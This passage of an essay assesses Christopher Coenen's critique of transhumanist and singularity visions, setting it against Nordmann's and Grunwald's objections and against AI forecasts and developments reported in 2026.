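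The evidence about companies is mixed. In 2014 Coenen thought that Google's work on AI, robotics and longevity gave the impression of an "unequivocally transhumanist agenda". Google had in fact made Kurzweil a key figure in its AI work, though it may have wanted him for his technical skills. Coenen also quotes Google's founders. Larry Page talked about an implant that would supply facts when its owner thought of a question, which does resemble the transhumanist merging of people and machines. Sergey Brin said only that people should presume machines will some day reason and do things better than humans can, and many people with no interest in immortality would agree. Intel's "Countdown to the Singularity" was the title of a conference, and Bill Gates's praise for Kurzweil appeared on the back of a book. These show that singularity language was respectable in the industry, but not that it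 affected products or budgets.

Private funding is better evidence. Coenen writes that Peter Thiel, who made his fortune with PayPal, supported transhumanists financially and in other ways, and that Itskov founded an organisation for this purpose. Coenen also traces some of transhumanism's influence on academic bioethics to funding from another technology billionaire, James Martin. He adds that some leading British bioethicists had expressed transhumanist views before these became fashionable among the rich, so in their case the money probably strengthened an existing line of thought.

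The military evidence mostly shows that the armed forces and transhumanists had common interests. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was among the institutions that launched or supported the NBIC initiative. The workshop's list of visions included uncrewed combat vehicles and brain–machine connections that would ensure military superiority. Armed forces have reasons to want lighter equipment or better sensors without a theory of human destiny, and the transhumanists may have adopted military goals to win a powerful sponsor. To show that the vision influenced military decisions, a researcher would have to find a programme whose aims changed because of it.

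### The ideological imbalance

Coenen thinks participants in debates about new technology apply a double standard to irrational beliefs. They guard against fundamentalists and unscientific thinking among those who reject technology, but at the enthusiastic end of the debate, he writes, the boundaries with myth and ideologies of salvation are "permeable". He calls this an "ideological imbalance". He also warns technology assessors not to repeat the cliché of an irrational public facing purely rational scientists.

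The nanotechnology example fits this description fairly well. Drexler had promised abundance and long life since the 1980s, and scientists broke with him mainly after Joy turned his ideas into a public scare. Soon afterwards, a government workshop in Washington discussed uploading minds. But there were also technical objections to Drexler's machines, and Smalley could be right to reject grey goo as bad science, whatever he thought of other people's optimism.

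Coenen thinks the imbalance damages science itself. When researchers market their work with promises of salvation, they offer technical fixes for fears about death and the end of history, and they weaken the standards for judging those promises. The obvious remedy is to apply the same tests to hopes and fears, so a ministry that demands evidence from people who warn of catastrophe should also demand it from people who promise a golden age.

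### What the humanities can add

Technology assessors cannot do all of this alone. Coenen asks historians to remind participants in these debates of their history. In the early 2000s, he writes, it was mainly American conservatives who noticed that the quarrel between visionaries and their opponents went back to the 1920s and 1930s. He asks scholars of religion and philosophy to explain how transhumanism resembles and differs from older beliefs such as Gnosticism. He also wants the humanities to examine the transhumanist view of the body, in which almost everything except brain activity is an obstacle.

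Scholars also need to look at the critics of transhumanism, who Coenen argues often depend on its imagery. Aldous Huxley, George Orwell and C. S. Lewis all wrote against the hopes of the early transhumanists, and their pictures of the future still influence academic debate. A discussion limited to cyborg paradise or *Brave New World* leaves out most of the futures that people might want.

Lösch and colleagues therefore recommend "thinking in alternatives". Every vision favours some options and obscures others, and the assessor should bring the obscured ones back into consideration. Their example is the care of older people. A vision of care robots turns a shortage of care into a technical problem, so nobody asks whether care homes could organise their work differently. The assessor compares the robot with such low-tech and non-technical solutions. Frey and Schneider go further and want assessors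 to help employees and patients develop their own visions, because these groups rarely have the means to make themselves heard. In their view, official plans for digital industry typically promise a technical revolution but leave the economic order as it is.

### Coenen's political criticism

In 2008 Coenen wrote about an "enhancement society", one organised around raising performance. He sees the debate about enhancement as partly a debate about whether people want to live in such a society. He objects above all to ranking human beings by their cognitive abilities. In the 2014 essay he accuses the philosophers John Harris and Julian Savulescu of "aggressive ableism" and of regarding disabled people much as the old eugenicists did. He supports this severe charge in the essay only by citing an article he had co-written the year before.

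His concern with right-wing libertarianism also began early. The nanotechnology study described the Extropians as a small subculture whose members gave themselves names such as Max More and wanted to do without taxes and the state's legal system. Ten years later Coenen wrote that transhumanism had become a substitute religion for much of a "digital upper class". By 2025 he was lecturing on oligarchs. Thiel, whom he had mentioned in 2014 as a patron of transhumanists, was by then one of his main examples of a threat to democracy. The ideas had changed much less than the wealth and political power of the people who held them.

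This criticism goes beyond what vision assessment alone can establish. The method can show that a billionaire funds a movement and what its members believe. To show that the belief, rather than money or ordinary political ambition, explains an attack on democratic institutions, Coenen would need evidence that it influenced decisions, which is often missing in other cases too. The criticism is also in tension with his work for parliament. Grunwald attributes TAB's success to a clear separation between scientific and political roles, while Coenen, speaking for himself in Berlin in 2025, considered revolutionary action all the more necessary. The two positions are compatible if he keeps the roles apart, but a politician who hears both may find it harder to accept his next assessment as impartial.

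## Where believers in the singularity and other critics disagree with Coenen

Kurzweil and other transhumanists oppose Coenen's view, saying that the singularity is a forecast based on trends and that calling it a religion is a way of avoiding the evidence. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, has no more sympathy for transhumanism than Coenen has, but he objects to scholars taking it up. In *If and Then* (2007), he warns that debating remote possibilities makes them look real and draws attention away from present problems.

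### The transhumanists' defence

Kurzweil responded in *The Singularity Is Near* to the charge that his views were religious. The American writer George Gilder had described them as offering a substitute to people who had lost their traditional faith. Kurzweil granted that there were similarities but said he had not been looking for a faith. As an inventor, he needed to know what computers would be able to do by the time a product reached the market, so he began to chart their price and performance. When he extended the curves, they implied machines as capable as human beings within a few decades, and he turned to questions about death and destiny afterwards.

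This is a serious defence. Kurzweil names a quantity that anyone can measure, explains how its growth should lead to machine intelligence, and gives dates by which his predictions can be proved wrong. Readers can also check whether he is on course before then by looking at the price of computing each year. This, rather than the dates, distinguishes him from a prophet such as the American preacher William Miller, whose followers expected Christ to return in 1844. Miller had calculated his date from scripture, so nothing that happened in 1840 could have shown whether he was on course.

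Other transhumanists accept that transhumanism has religious roots and see nothing wrong with that. James Hughes, a sociologist who used to direct the World Transhumanist Association, argued in the journal *Zygon* in 2012 that transhumanism expresses very old hopes for a transformed life, which people before the Enlightenment could pursue only through religion and magic. Some transhumanists also keep their religion, among them the members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, so their transhumanism is not a substitute for religion, though it may well be religious.

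Hughes and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh answered the TESCREAL critique in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They object that Gebru and Torres treat movements with different members and aims as one sinister project. They also point out that left-wing thinkers have held versions of many of these ideas, which Coenen's history of Bernal, Haldane and the cosmists supports, and they want the left to develop its own hopes for technology. Their objection to grouping the movements together has little bearing on Coenen's historical essays. It applies more to his 2025 talk in Berlin, whose announcement presented the seven ideologies as the common outlook of today's oligarchs.

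### Nordmann's objection

Nordmann starts from a pattern of reasoning he calls the "if and then" syndrome. A speaker suggests that something might become possible, then names a consequence that demands attention now, and so treats a mere possibility as inevitable. One of his examples is Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research against ageing, who said he saw no difference between saving lives through medicine and by defeating ageing. Withholding a treatment that stops ageing might amount to murder if doctors already had one. They do not, and the argument turns a legitimate hypothetical question into an accusation against anyone who doubts the research today.

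One way to lose the "if" is to extrapolate from past progress. According to the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. The minutes included a projection that, at a similar rate of progress, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that controlling a device by concentration and communicating a thought are different achievements, so progress in the first can't be extrapolated to the second. The date proved too early. In 2023 Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had produced 62 words a minute through a brain implant that picked up her attempts to speak. That is well under half the speed of conversation, and detecting attempted speech is still some way from reading thoughts.

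Another way is to make all technology look alike. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were already attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann answers that these technologies make the world more manageable for people whose bodies remain limited. A person can welcome glasses for bad eyes and a pacemaker for a weak heart without wanting to redesign the species.

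Nordmann's last example is about AI and comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption that could turn out to be false. He concluded that it was important to consider the possibility that intelligent machines would exist by then. Nordmann thinks this reverses the burden of proof, because Bostrom treats the lack of proof that something is impossible as a reason to prepare for it. Nordmann says that with climate change, people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

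Nordmann argues that speculative talk matters because it uses up scarce ethical attention. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, complained that ethicists worried about devices that read thoughts while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could alter moods and personalities. They added that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate, because the debate made their promises more credible.

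Nordmann also thinks that people who try to judge a distant future have no sound basis for doing so. They can appeal to a fixed human nature, which is historically implausible, or to present values, which the people of that future may not share. He would rather ask why anyone should accept a particular promise now, because people can judge only from their present situation.

Nordmann does not want to forbid improbable scenarios. Philosophers have long used them without believing in them, as Descartes did with his deceiving demon. Nordmann even says that ethics should begin with vision assessment, and he thanks Coenen for comments on the article. Coenen agrees with much of Nordmann's objection. Heil and Coenen (2013) wrote in *Zukünfte menschlicher Natur* that the ethical debate on enhancement was so speculative that it was often of little use to policy advisers.

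### Grunwald's reply

In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, Grunwald replies that ignoring speculative debates would be a mistake, because even visions that nobody can carry out affect funding and public opinion. Drexler's assembler came no closer to being built, but Grunwald thinks it influenced both Joy's warning and American spending on nanotechnology.

His German example is the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, whose supporters hoped for an almost endless supply of nuclear energy. Public acceptance of nuclear power collapsed during construction, particularly after the Chernobyl disaster, and the finished plant never produced electricity. The project still cost about seven billion marks and fuelled a bitter social conflict. Kalkar shows that a failed promise can be expensive, but it is a less convincing parallel for mind uploading, because engineers knew how to build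 a breeder reactor.

Grunwald (2015), in *Die hermeneutische Erweiterung der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, distinguishes three kinds of cases. In the first, analysts can predict the future, and in the second, they can narrow it to a few scenarios. In the third, which includes human enhancement, the imagined futures diverge too widely for either method to work. He says the debates in these cases reveal something only about the people who conduct them, such as their hopes and unspoken worries. Advisers can use that knowledge to make democratic debate more transparent, which he admits is a far more modest service than a forecast. In a chapter on nanotechnology, Grunwald adds that such work is exploratory philosophy and should never be presented as applied ethics.

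Nordmann and Grunwald have since worked together. Nordmann joined Lösch, Konrad and colleagues in a paper on why technology assessors should analyse imagined futures, and ITAS lists a 2023 book on technology and interpretation that he and Grunwald edited with a third colleague. But Grunwald's reply does not remove the problem that studying visions takes attention from other subjects. A vision may have effects and still deserve less attention than deep-brain stimulation. How much it deserves depends on how far it changes budgets and laws, and Coenen's evidence is weakest on that point.

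### Whether a religious ancestry counts against a prediction

The origin of an idea cannot settle whether it is true, and philosophers call rejecting a claim for its origin alone the genetic fallacy. Johannes Kepler looked for order in the movements of the planets because he believed God had arranged them geometrically, and astronomers still use his laws. Heil and Coenen point out that Wells, Haldane and Bernal, as well as pioneering transhumanism, helped prepare the way for scientific forecasting and modern research policy, and already practised a kind of technology assessment. If these origins discredited the singularity, they would also discredit technology assessment, Coenen's own field.

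Coenen avoids the fallacy in his main historical essay. He mentions Nordmann's objection and the question of whether the visions are serious predictions, but sets both aside to explain why people find the visions attractive. In his other 2014 essay, he insists that transhumanism differs from religion, but also calls transhumanism the ersatzreligion of "a civilisation whose process of enlightenment has stopped halfway through".

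His explanation is still useful to someone who has to judge the forecast. Suppose an engineer would believe in the singularity whatever the evidence, because the alternative is to accept death. The engineer's confidence then gives other people no reason to share the belief, and they should look only at the data. The history also suggests checking a forecast most carefully where it offers its audience what they most want. An obvious example is Kurzweil's hope that people his age can live long enough to live for ever. But sceptics have motives too, and someone who finds the idea of superior machines humiliating may dismiss good evidence for them.

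### The forecasts in 2026

The evidence about AI has changed a great deal since Coenen wrote most of his work. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI had that month released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. In 2007, Nordmann gave Bostrom's scenario of human-level AI by 2050 as an example of an incredible future, but that date now looks cautious.

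Some forecasters expect much faster change, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is no longer extreme. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

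Besides capable AI, however, the singularity requires a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the evidence for such a loop is mixed. OpenAI has published figures on its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. From these figures, the evaluation organisation METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A feedback loop could produce such a result, but so could ordinary human discoveries, and the figures come from one company.

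Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). AI may be starting to speed up its own development, but these reports do not show that the process will sustain itself.

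Kurzweil has been right about many things his critics doubted, but rapid progress in AI is not evidence for every claim he connects with it. An AI proof of a mathematical conjecture does not show that anyone can record a living brain, that a running copy would be the same person, or that intelligence will fill the universe. Transhumanists can reply that a superintelligence would solve these problems. It might well solve the technical ones, but greater intelligence may not settle what counts as the same person. Arguing that people will live for ever if superintelligence arrives repeats the pattern Nordmann described.

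### Whether visions cause decisions or decorate them

Much of Coenen's evidence leaves open whether officials and engineers would have made the same decisions without the grand language. Jeffrey (2025) addressed this problem in a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*. Jeffrey interviewed transhumanists about their expectations and how these affected decisions to invest money and effort, then asked engineers, scientists and innovators whether such visions affected current technology.

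Jeffrey argues that the visions have social and material effects, including on research priorities and funding. Transhumanism is flexible enough for very different people to organise around it, but it also divides them. Jeffrey is more sympathetic to the visions than Coenen is, and values them as an optimistic alternative to popular stories of a dark future.

Interviews are better evidence of why people made decisions than conference titles and book covers are, but people are often poor judges of their own reasons. An engineer may sincerely credit science fiction for a career that a good salary would explain equally well. A stronger test would compare how often similar projects won funding with and without a transhumanist promise.

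The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, provides a different kind of evidence. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Nobody could have drafted it without the idea of superintelligence, so the vision is part of the decision itself, whereas a ministry could have funded the same research on nanomaterials without ever hearing of Drexler. This does not mean that transhumanists have much power over Congress. The sponsors want to prevent what many transhumanists hope for, and the recent progress of AI gave them reasons of their own.

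The bill also raises the question of whether warnings need the same assessment as promises. Coenen has examined both for other technologies. The nanotechnology study covered Drexler's horror scenarios, and Heil and Coenen discuss hopeful and fearful accounts of the future of human nature together. Applying the method to current warnings of AI catastrophe is a natural extension of his argument. An assessor would ask what kind of system a warning is about, which steps in the argument have experimental support, who gains if legislators believe it, and which less dramatic harms it draws attention away from. Nordmann likewise criticises both supporters and opponents of enhancement, because both take the imagined future for granted.

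Assessors can test promises and warnings in the same way but respond to them differently. If a promise of abundance proves false, the public loses money, whereas ignoring a true warning could lead to many deaths. It can therefore be reasonable to act on a warning even if it is less likely to be right than a promise. Taken too far, this reasoning would justify almost any measure against a large enough imagined disaster, so the evidence for each step still matters.

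### Whether the goal is good

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed about the dates. Coenen describes the transhumanism of Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosophers Harris and Savulescu as "deeply misanthropic, even malign". He also accuses the two philosophers of ableism, or prejudice against disabled people.

He likens them to the old eugenicists, but the article he cites does not support the comparison. Heil and Coenen recount how eugenicists wanted to segregate or sterilise people they called "feebleminded", and do not name any of the four men. They also write that present-day transhumanism distances itself from every form of negative eugenics, the attempt to stop supposedly inferior people from having children.

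Minsky and Moravec did expect machines to take over from human beings. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Minsky answered yes, but added that the robots would be our children. He thought people owed it to all the creatures that had lived and died in the course of evolution not to let their work go to waste. Moravec wrote in *Robot* (1999) that people should give these descendants every advantage and bow out when they could no longer contribute. Both men sound proud of these descendants rather than hostile to humanity. Still, parents do not usually expect their children to replace the whole species, and billions of people who would not want to be replaced have never agreed to the plan.

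Harris answered the charge of ableism long before Coenen made it. He wrote in *One Principle and Three Fallacies of Disability Studies* (2001) that no disability, however severe, implies lesser moral worth, and that wanting to prevent or repair a condition is not a judgement on the people who have it. Savulescu argued in *Procreative Beneficence* (2001) that parents who can choose among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life, but that nobody should force them to. A year later he defended deaf couples' freedom to choose a deaf child, which the old eugenicists would hardly have allowed, although he considers deafness a disadvantage.

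These writings are difficult to reconcile with Coenen's comparison, but a milder criticism still applies. Savulescu accepts selection for traits such as intelligence even if it increases social inequality. Heil and Coenen observe that liberal supporters of enhancement reject state coercion and rely on individual choices, which people make under social pressure to perform. As a result, the alternative of improving shared infrastructure gets little attention. Nordmann similarly says that supporters of enhancement treat a human being as a set of functions to improve one at a time, while their opponents ask what kind of world allows people to use the abilities they have.

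Someone who cannot climb stairs might be helped by a better body or by a building with a lift. Researchers can compare what each would cost and how many people it would help, but they cannot use the same methods to determine whether Bernal's future, in which minds spread through space and the last human bodies disappear, would be a success.
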